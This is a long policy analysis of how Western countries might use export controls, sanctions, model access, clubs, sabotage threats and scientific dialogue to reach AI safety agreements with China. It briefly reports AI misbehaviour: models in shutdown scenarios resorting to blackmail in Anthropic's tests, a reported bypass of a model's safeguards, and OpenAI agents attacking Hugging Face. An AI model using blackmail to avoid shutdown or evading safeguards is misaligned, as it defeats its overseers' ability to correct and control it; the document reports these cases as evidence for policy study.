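Singer argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. In such a deal, the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Singer also considers a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Singer thinks both countries now have their own reasons to manage extreme risks, so the United States doesn't need to offer China concessions to talk about them.

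That argument is convincing for the narrow dialogue Singer has in mind. If the United States made concessions in exchange for test methods or incident reports, China would learn to withhold things it might have shared for nothing. The argument is less convincing for pacing, because a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is not enough when each side gains by racing. Something has to change those incentives. So Singer could be right about this year's talks while Goldstein and Salib are right about a later agreement.

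Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also argues that governments must insulate safety talks from their economic contest. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could be another attempt to contain China, and a threat to hold back Chinese AI would seem to confirm this. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes similar suspicion in Beijing. When the writer told a Chinese counterpart there how the superpowers slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

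The damage threats do to trust matters most when an agreement depends on it. If both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, neither wants to race if the other holds back, and China will hold back if it is at least 42% confident that the United States will too. Threatening a penalty of 10 for racing would lower that threshold to 26%. But if the threat convinced China that the United States only wanted to win, China's confidence could fall below 26%, and the threat would then cause a race.

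Another objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group agrees that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that this drive began long before the controls. China also continued the drive after the controls loosened, and it discouraged companies from buying the H200s that Trump had approved. The controls probably sped up China's chipmaking efforts, but lifting them now wouldn't slow those efforts much.

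China's reluctance is a bigger problem for Goldstein and Salib than for Huang, because access to American chips is good leverage only if Beijing wants it. So far, Chinese companies have wanted the chips more than their government has. The government may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again. If so, it might value a longer and firmer offer more than it valued the H200 licences.

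### What a better offer might look like

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which China could get advanced chips if others could verify its assurances about how it used them. Only the few countries that make the chips would have to take part at first. The paper concedes that any such system encourages countries to smuggle chips or develop their own, but argues that it would be less hostile to China than today's controls, which give China no way to regain access.

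Rented computing power would suit a bargain with China better than chips, because a government could break its promise after the chips were delivered and keep using them for years. McGuire notes that an American provider could cut off a Chinese customer, although his host pointed out that the provider would first have to know which customers were Chinese. The November rule requires overseas data centres to find this out. Washington could now offer to restore some rented access in stages as China accepted checks on its largest training runs, and withdraw it if China broke the agreement.

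Beijing would dislike depending on access that the United States could shut off, so it would probably also ask for some chips of its own. It would also want to know who could cancel the deal. Some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, which could make a president's promise of access even less reliable. Congress could instead pass a law stating in advance which chips China would get for which steps.

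## What other pressure and rewards could Western countries use?

Apart from chips, Western countries have tools that work fairly well on companies and smaller states but poorly on the Chinese government. The European Union can make American developers test their models, and the United States can attach conditions to data centres in the Gulf. Neither has much else to offer or withhold that China needs as badly as computing power.

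| Tool | Who holds it | Whom it could move | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Mainly the EU | American developers | American tariffs, late products |
| Financial sanctions | Mainly the US | Single companies, smaller states | Lost trade, retaliation |
| Investment limits | Mainly the US | Chinese startups, slightly | Lost returns |
| Frontier models and cloud services | US companies and government | Allies and other customers | Lost sales and trust, or misuse |
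| A share in AI's gains | Mainly the US | China, in principle | A smaller prize |
| Data centre deals | Mainly the US | Gulf states and other buyers | Computing power moves abroad |
| Threat of sabotage | The US and China | Whoever is ahead | Risk of war |

### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies, so a frontier developer must follow it or give up a market of 450 million people. Google's parent company earns more than a quarter of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so it would rather comply than leave. But a Chinese lab that earned 1% of its revenue in Europe would leave before paying the maximum fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue.

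In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and within a month OpenAI had added age checks and clearer privacy information to get the service restored. In January 2025 the regulator acted against DeepSeek, which replied that European law didn't apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model.

European law could still help indirectly with China. If it made American companies accept audits, Beijing could no longer complain that the United States was asking China for checks it refused at home. But a developer can largely avoid the EU AI Act by keeping its strongest model for internal use.

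Using this leverage has drawbacks. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The US government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and in December 2025 it named companies, including Mistral, that it might penalise in return.

The EU also buys about a seventh of China's exports, so it could threaten to restrict them. When it imposed extra tariffs of up to 35.3% on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China retaliated against European brandy, pork and dairy products and kept subsidising its carmakers. China would probably respond the same way in a dispute over AI.

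### Sanctions and investment limits

The United States can do more damage with financial sanctions than any other country can, because banks worldwide need dollars. Among Chinese banks, Washington has sanctioned only small ones, such as the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over its dealings with Iran. Cutting a large Chinese bank off from dollars would badly hurt American trade too.

Penalties on a single company have worked better. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its board and, for ten years, host a compliance team chosen by the US government.

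That team resembles the embedded evaluators Amodei wants in AI companies, so a Chinese company has already accepted something similar. But ZTE couldn't operate without American parts, and Washington offered it a clear way out. Beijing has since worked hard to make other companies less vulnerable to such pressure.

Investment limits have achieved less. In December 2021 the US government barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company that was about to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. SenseTime briefly postponed the listing but still raised about $740 million.

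Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has also stopped Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Startups may miss the money, though state funds can replace much of it. The rule applies equally to careful and reckless labs. Exempting labs that let outsiders test their models would give labs a small reason to allow it.

Sanctions are probably more useful for enforcing an AI agreement than for getting one. They rarely win major concessions from hostile autocracies, but a country that broke an agreement would also lose whatever it got for signing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcement, but note that few people have worked out concrete methods.

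### Access to models and cloud services

At an unofficial meeting in Singapore in spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model the company had declined to release publicly. Semafor notes that Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times report, says US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed.

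Anthropic's refusal was sensible, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Access would also have given Chinese labs a chance to copy some of the model's abilities. But if US officials were right about Beijing's role, the Chinese government wanted access that an American company could grant.

Anthropic could have offered China a safer reward than Mythos itself by using the model to check software that the US and China both rely on and sharing the fixes. China could have promised to do the same with its own models. Such offers lose value quickly as Chinese models get better at cyber tasks.

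The United States has little ordinary access to AI models left to withdraw from China. OpenAI blocked Chinese users of its developer tools in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Other countries have more access to lose, but they could switch to open Chinese models, which are perhaps four to nine months behind American ones. Few governments would change an important policy to avoid switching, though some might do so for help with cyber defence, where Chinese models are further behind.

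The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how badly this tool can work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the first known American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order, issued after a way to bypass the safeguards was reported, also covered foreigners inside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended access to the models for all customers.

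The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and they had probably kept very little from anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that had caused the alarm. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but outsiders can easily repeat the test on an open model.

Losing access to Anthropic's Mythos model hurt allies more than rivals. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU had negotiated for weeks for access, then lost it within days. Shutting out foreign safety institutes also left fewer experts able to study the model. The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. Washington could make membership conditional on safety testing and incident reporting, but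 this would work only if partners believed their access would last.

Cutting off cloud services is quicker and more disruptive. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Such cases encourage India and Europe to build their own cloud services, which makes later cutoffs less effective.

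### A share in the gains

Governments could also promise to share what AI produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree, before either knows who will win the AI race, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed share to the chance of winning or losing everything.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the AI race and China 20%, and they agree to split the gains in the same proportions. If the value of power and resources to each country rises with their square root, a fifth of them is worth 45% as much as all of them. On a scale where having everything is worth 100, the deal is then worth 45 to China, compared with 20 from racing, and 89 to the United States, compared with 80. If both countries instead value resources in proportion to their size,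 neither gains from the deal unless it also makes a catastrophe less likely.

The winner would have no incentive to keep this promise once it had superintelligence. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a constraint. A more believable offer would provide benefits early, such as joint medical research or cheap access to scientific models, while either side could still withdraw.

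### Conditions on data centres abroad

The Gulf states want to host large AI data centres, and the US government has already obtained concessions from them in return. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in April 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In November 2025 the US government let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

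Each of those purchases would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. By the earlier estimate, that many H100s could do 10²⁷ calculations in about five months, enough to train a frontier model. But the conditions governments have made public mostly concern theft, smuggling and Chinese influence.

Washington could also require anyone who trains a large model in these data centres to give outside evaluators access and report incidents. The Gulf states would probably agree, since they already made a bigger sacrifice by giving up Chinese partners. Washington should ask before it delivers the chips, because the hosts would have leverage of their own afterwards.

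Applying conditions to nearly every country is harder. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, with higher limits for buyers that met American security standards. Countries such as Poland and Switzerland resented being left out of the most trusted group. Trump cancelled the plan before companies had to comply.

### A club with common safety rules

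Western countries could combine these rewards and penalties by forming a club. Members would follow common rules on testing and incident reporting, trade AI goods and services freely with each other, and restrict sales to outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar for climate policy in 2015. In his model, voluntary agreements collapsed because each country preferred to let others pay, but fairly small tariffs on outsiders led many countries to join.

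A country might save 10 a year by ignoring the club's rules but lose 50 if nobody sold it AI goods. By the same arithmetic as for the Montreal Protocol, it would gain by joining once club members supplied more than 20% of those goods.

But a country with its own frontier developers has another reason to stay out, because it can overtake members that slow down. If members supply a share *s* of the goods and this advantage is worth 30*s*, the country gains by joining only if 50*s* exceeds 10 + 30*s*, so members must supply more than half of the goods. If the advantage is worth 50*s* or more, no club is large enough. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, new members mainly raised the cost of staying out.

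A club of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be large enough to attract most countries that want big data centres if it offered access to advanced chips. It would be weaker if it offered only models, because outsiders could download Chinese ones. China has the strongest reason to stay out and already does without much of what the club could withhold.

The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India have joined. Adding safety rules to Pax Silica would be easier than starting a new group, but most countries trade more with China than with the United States, and some would leave if membership meant choosing between them. China would also need a real chance to join, or the group would look like another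 attempt to contain it.

A club can't rely on trade alone to stop an outsider determined to build superintelligence. In that case, Scher and colleagues would have their coalition resort to force. They also expect that leaders who suspected a secret project might be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a plan for using the threat of force without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it earlier that year with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang.

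The plan is based on the fear that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. If one country seemed close, others would sabotage its project, and the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

Sabotage could begin with secretly corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power stations. Under the plan, governments would explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, the plan threatens an attack before the rival succeeds.

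**Detection.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly. A government might also watch its rival's chips but miss a better algorithm, much as many US officials failed to foresee DeepSeek's R1.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. If spies notice 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about a third of alarms are real. If they raise a false alarm in just 1% of those years, about 83% of alarms are real.

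Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states' poor view of each other's AI projects makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, calls this second argument circular, because a state can't convincingly threaten to sabotage activity it can't yet see. Ordinary spying provides some initial information, but it probably isn't reliable enough to justify bombing a data centre.

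**Red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human direction. MIRI thinks intervening at that point would be too late, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They add that vague threats can work, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response.

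That comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, but AI has taken over research gradually, so nobody can identify the day when a lab crosses the line. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to see, such as a limit on the number of chips in one place.

**Sabotage might not stop AI developers.** They can go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still help by steering developers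 away from the riskiest methods and making them spend money on protection.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could slow AI only temporarily, because better algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that governments preparing to fight each other would train AI systems to seek power.

**Escalation.** Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither of two rival countries could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that constant fear of attack could make both dangerously quick to strike. As cyber defences improve, missiles might become the only way left to attack these sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that sabotage also requires security good enough to keep out criminals but poor enough to let a rival government in.

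Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would risk war anyway, and that starting with small, deliberate steps gives both sides time to negotiate.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that such threats or attacks slow AI by at least six months. This figure is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are one researcher's judgements. Raising all three by ten points would give 39%, and lowering them by ten would give 15%.

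Delaney's example also shows why this is a poor tool for Western countries. It mostly helps whoever is behind, and the United States is ahead. China could use the threat to make Washington slow down, while an American threat would do little to a rival that was only catching up. The danger might also give China leverage to persuade Washington to negotiate.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they strengthen, hide and spread out their data centres to make them harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over limits on the pace of AI. Resilience would make a surprise attack less attractive. However, hidden and scattered data centres are much harder to inspect, so the promise not to attack would be more compatible with an agreement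 on pacing than hiding data centres would be.

### What allies could do without Washington

In theory, America's allies could slow American AI as well as Chinese AI, because Nvidia's chips also depend on the allies' memory chips and chipmaking machines. But they rely so heavily on American parts or troops that a threat to cut off Nvidia would not be believable.

They have a better chance as customers. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have an economy about as large as America's. If they all required the same independent tests before a frontier model went on sale, developers would struggle to ignore them, and punishing them all would cost Washington more than punishing the EU alone. They could also negotiate jointly for access to restricted models, instead of competing for Washington's favour.

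This would improve safety practice without slowing frontier development, since companies could keep developing models for internal use. Chatham House recommends more cooperation among middle powers, partly so they can build AI with limited resources and prepare for shared crises. They could share computing power for safety testing and agree not to offer looser rules to developers trying to avoid American ones.

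Allies would be more independent if they built their own frontier models, but this could make a global agreement harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a deal is simplest while the United States and China lead in AI and can each bring in their allies. Every new frontier power that sides with neither would be another government the deal has to satisfy.

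## What can persuasion and example achieve?

Persuasion has helped rival governments accept limits their leaders already had some reason to want, but it has probably never stopped an arms race by itself. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists changed the minds of some influential people about missile defence and nuclear testing. Similar contacts on AI have produced joint statements and shared tests, but nobody has traced a change in government policy to them.

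### How a new belief changes a choice

Soft power can change a government's estimate of the danger, its trust in its rival or its concern for its own reputation. In the earlier worked example, evidence that raised a government's estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% would make it willing to hold back, but only if it was at least 42% confident that its rival would too. If it were only 35% confident, a reassuring step that raised its confidence to 50% would lead it to hold back without any threat or payment.

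Reputation matters less, because praise and embarrassment can change a government's decision only when racing and restraint are worth nearly the same to it. At a risk of 17%, racing alone is worth 45.6 and mutual restraint 40, so a government that valued its reputation at 6 would hold back if its rival did. At a risk of 10%, it would have to value its reputation at more than 28.

### Pugwash and missile defence

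The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. Before then, American and Soviet scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The conferences are the best-known example of track-two dialogue, meaning talks between people who don't formally represent their governments.

In the 1960s the Americans used these meetings to argue against missile defences. They thought defences would fuel the arms race and reward whoever struck first, because the attacker's defences would face only the missiles the victim had left. Many Soviet officials found this strange. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

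Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* finds strong evidence that the meetings changed some scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument against missile defence in January 1964, but more sympathetic later that year after informal talks with Americans. The evidence that this influenced Soviet leaders is much weaker, because few records show what the scientists told them. Soviet leaders may have already concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they would have signed the treaty anyway. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they still had hopes for it and that the scientists' argument was crucial.

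Historians also disagree about how much the American scientists influenced Moscow. *Communicators in the Cold War* credits them with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista also thinks networks like theirs mattered, though many observers consider their influence negligible.

Critics at the time called Pugwash a Communist front. Governments did interfere. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), China's government controlled its delegation, and the US State Department barred some American advisers from separate talks with Soviet scientists. Official control may lead scientists to repeat government propaganda abroad, but it can also help this kind of diplomacy, because scientists who report to their government can take arguments home to people with power.

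### Seismic stations and nuclear locks

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said nobody could reliably detect small underground tests. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's purpose as showing that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban.

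American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. That same day, the Soviet leadership told its foreign ministry to inform Washington that it supported the scientists' agreement (*On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA*, 1986). One of the Americans suspected that the Soviets had motives other than science but thought the experiments were still worth doing (*Seismology Experts*, Los Angeles Times). That was sensible, because the instruments would record the same vibrations whatever Moscow's motives.

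In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same. Three physicists who took part in the exchanges between Soviet and American scientists write that Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*). But the Senate did not agree until six years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes doubts about monitoring as partly a pretext for delay. If so, better monitoring could embarrass the Reagan administration but not persuade it, because it wanted to keep testing anyway.

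A workshop in 1991 had a clearer effect. The American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a senior Soviet official that uranium from surplus warheads could become fuel for power stations. Both governments adopted the idea. Von Hippel and his co-authors recount that uranium from about 20,000 warheads provided roughly half the fuel for American reactors over 20 years.

Governments have also shared safety technology directly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. The effect of the designs on Soviet practice is harder to judge, because Soviet leaders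 already kept their warheads under tight central control.

Sharing later locks was more controversial. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered giving them to Pakistan but provided other security equipment instead. The officials feared revealing too much about American weapons, and Pakistan feared that the locks would contain a hidden switch to disable its own. Critics also worry that a country with safer weapons may feel free to deploy more of them.

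### Scientists' meetings, reports and institutes for AI

The closest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* lists among U.S.-China contacts. Its participants include leading Chinese scientists, some of whom advise their government. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called on states to prepare together for AI emergencies. Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel, but nobody has shown that their appeal contributed to the agreement.

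Private talks have continued when official ones stopped. In March 2026, two months before Trump and Xi agreed to restart a government dialogue, American and Chinese researchers met at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. However, these meetings are limited because the people who know most about unreleased AI models work for companies, which may not let them discuss what they know. Pugwash didn't have this problem, since many of the Americans there had worked on weapons or advised the government about them.

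The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts write it with advice from people nominated by some 30 countries, including China. It describes disagreements among scientists and does not recommend policies. That makes it easier for rival governments to accept, but a government that doubts the danger can point to the disagreements. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026.

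National AI safety institutes can do more, because they test models themselves. In November 2024, several governments formed an international network of these institutes. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that it left out China. Its members have jointly tested the same models and found that small differences in method can change the results. China set up a counterpart in February 2025. The network could invite that body to repeat a test on a public model, which would not reveal any company's secrets and might prevent later arguments about whose results to believe.

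### Knowledge that rivals can safely share

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, made chatbots better behaved but also far more useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation could also help a rival catch up, expose secrets to it, or let it plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

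| Knowledge | Benefit | What else a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify an agreement | Makes cheating harder | Little, if both sides inspect the tools |
| Common procedures for tests and incidents | Prevents misunderstandings | Little |
| Fixes for widely used software | Protects both countries | Clues to flaws in unpatched computers |
| Ways to protect model weights | Keeps models from criminals | Protection against spies |
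| Ways to make models follow instructions | Reduces unintended behaviour | More useful models |
| Detailed tests for biological weapons skills | Reveals dangerous models | Information about weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues consider the first two the most suitable for cooperation. For anything else, a useful test is whether it would help a developer that cared nothing about safety. Such a developer would want a better way to make models follow instructions, but would have little use for a form for reporting accidents.

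Researchers can also publish evidence of dangerous behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented situations where, for example, an executive planned to shut the model down. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Anthropic also published the code, so Chinese researchers could repeat the experiment.

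A warning from a rival is weak evidence. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. American companies are 90% likely to publish a warning if the danger is real, but the official suspects there is a 60% chance they would publish one even if it weren't, to slow China down. Their warning would then raise the official's estimate only to about 14%. The same warning from a trusted Chinese laboratory, equally likely to warn of a real danger but with a false alarm rate of 10%, would raise the estimate to 50%.

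Governments can easily waste this kind of evidence by using it to promote their own industry. When CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick used it to declare that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The test results may have been sound, but a Chinese reader could reasonably take them for advertising.

### When does restraint set an example?

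Rivals have responded to unilateral restraint in different ways. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and the United States joined it five months later. The pause lasted until 1961, and von Hippel and colleagues think it helped lead to the 1963 test ban. Gorbachev paused testing again in 1985, but Reagan did not join him, and Soviet testing resumed in 1987. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from American ships and foreign bases, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built more of them.

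Restraint reassures a rival mainly when the rival already thinks the race is dangerous. A rival that sees little danger treats restraint as an opportunity. By 1991, Bush and Gorbachev both feared that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. Chinese officials probably don't fear AI that much yet, so a large American slowdown might just encourage China to catch up.

Small steps are less risky. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government announce a modest concession, carry it out whatever the other side says, then wait for a response before going further. Letting independent evaluators into AI companies, as Amodei proposes, would suit this approach because it would sacrifice little of the American lead.

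*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source software, which would also benefit China. Anthropic already uses Mythos for a similar purpose in Project Glasswing, with about 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations is Chinese, but Chinese users can still install any fixes to open-source software.

### Does hostile language make cooperation harder?

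*The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) tested whether hostile language makes voters less willing to cooperate with an enemy. In 2018, about 900 Americans read about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but now favoured it to defeat the terrorist group ISIS. Some read only that he had opposed cooperation, while others read that he had called Iran's leaders a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to a deal with the devil.

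When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language cut the predicted share of people who strongly supported cooperation from 20% to 9%, and raised the share who strongly opposed it from 7% to 16%. When he was a Democrat, the study's coefficients imply that strong support fell only from about 18% to 13%, a drop that might be due to chance.

In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci applies a similar finding to Amodei. Falcucci argues that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. Amodei's words are much milder than the senator's, and the participants were American voters, not Chinese officials. Leaders can also change course, as Ronald Reagan did when he signed the INF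 Treaty with the Soviet Union, which he had called an "evil empire".

Talk of an AI race may do more damage than insults. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that it makes sharing safety information politically sensitive. Such talk also helps people in Washington get what they want. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

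Supporters of talks can feed distrust as well. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, one of the former US officials who valued the AI dialogue for its insight into China, spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities. That argument might win over sceptics in Congress, but it gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who reveal nothing.

Warnings about an AI race affect voters less than politicians might expect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 experiment in which most messages about an AI arms race had little effect. The exception was Elon Musk's warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war, which cut agreement with higher spending on military AI by 27%. A similar warning from Stephen Hawking had no clear effect, so the Musk result may be due to wording or chance. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April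 2026 poll, found that most American voters chose stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

### Would a serious accident bring states together?

Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two international conventions, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Radiation had spread across Europe, and Swedish monitors had detected it before Moscow admitted the accident, so nobody could deny what had happened. In contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, each superpower accused the other of bad faith and relations got worse. Covid-19 also harmed both the United States and China, but they spent much of the pandemic arguing over where it began.

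An AI accident could raise both governments' estimates of the danger while also showing them how powerful AI had become. In the worked example, the prisoner's dilemma would remain even if the accident raised their estimates of the risk from 10% to 30%, provided it also raised the value they placed on winning from 100 to more than 136.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a minor accident, and so far it has neither stopped the United States and China from talking nor slowed the race between them. In September the United States proposed the incident channel to China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao praising the proposal because it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". But 12 days before the United States announced the proposal, three US agencies had accused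 six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and in November the United States tightened its chip controls.

A larger accident would probably help most if it clearly started in one country, hurt the other too, and left evidence that both believed. The two governments could agree now on who would investigate such an accident and which records companies must keep. Otherwise they might spend the weeks after it blaming each other.

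### How much has American policy weakened Western persuasion?

The United States has made it harder for Western countries to persuade others. It has put tariffs on its allies, voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI and briefly cut off allied users from Anthropic's best models. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults had confidence in Trump on world affairs. Confidence in Xi was even lower, at about 25%, so China hasn't simply gained the influence the United States has lost.

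Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that Trump's approach might make a deal with China easier. If Washington cared less about promoting a liberal international order, Beijing would have less reason to see every proposal as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. The dialogue that Trump and Xi have since opened gives this argument some support. But a leader who cares mainly about deals must also be trusted to keep them, and Washington has repeatedly changed its terms on chips.

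Other Western countries can still make the case for cooperation, and the public may be receptive. A survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. Support was weakest in the United States and China, whose agreement matters most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

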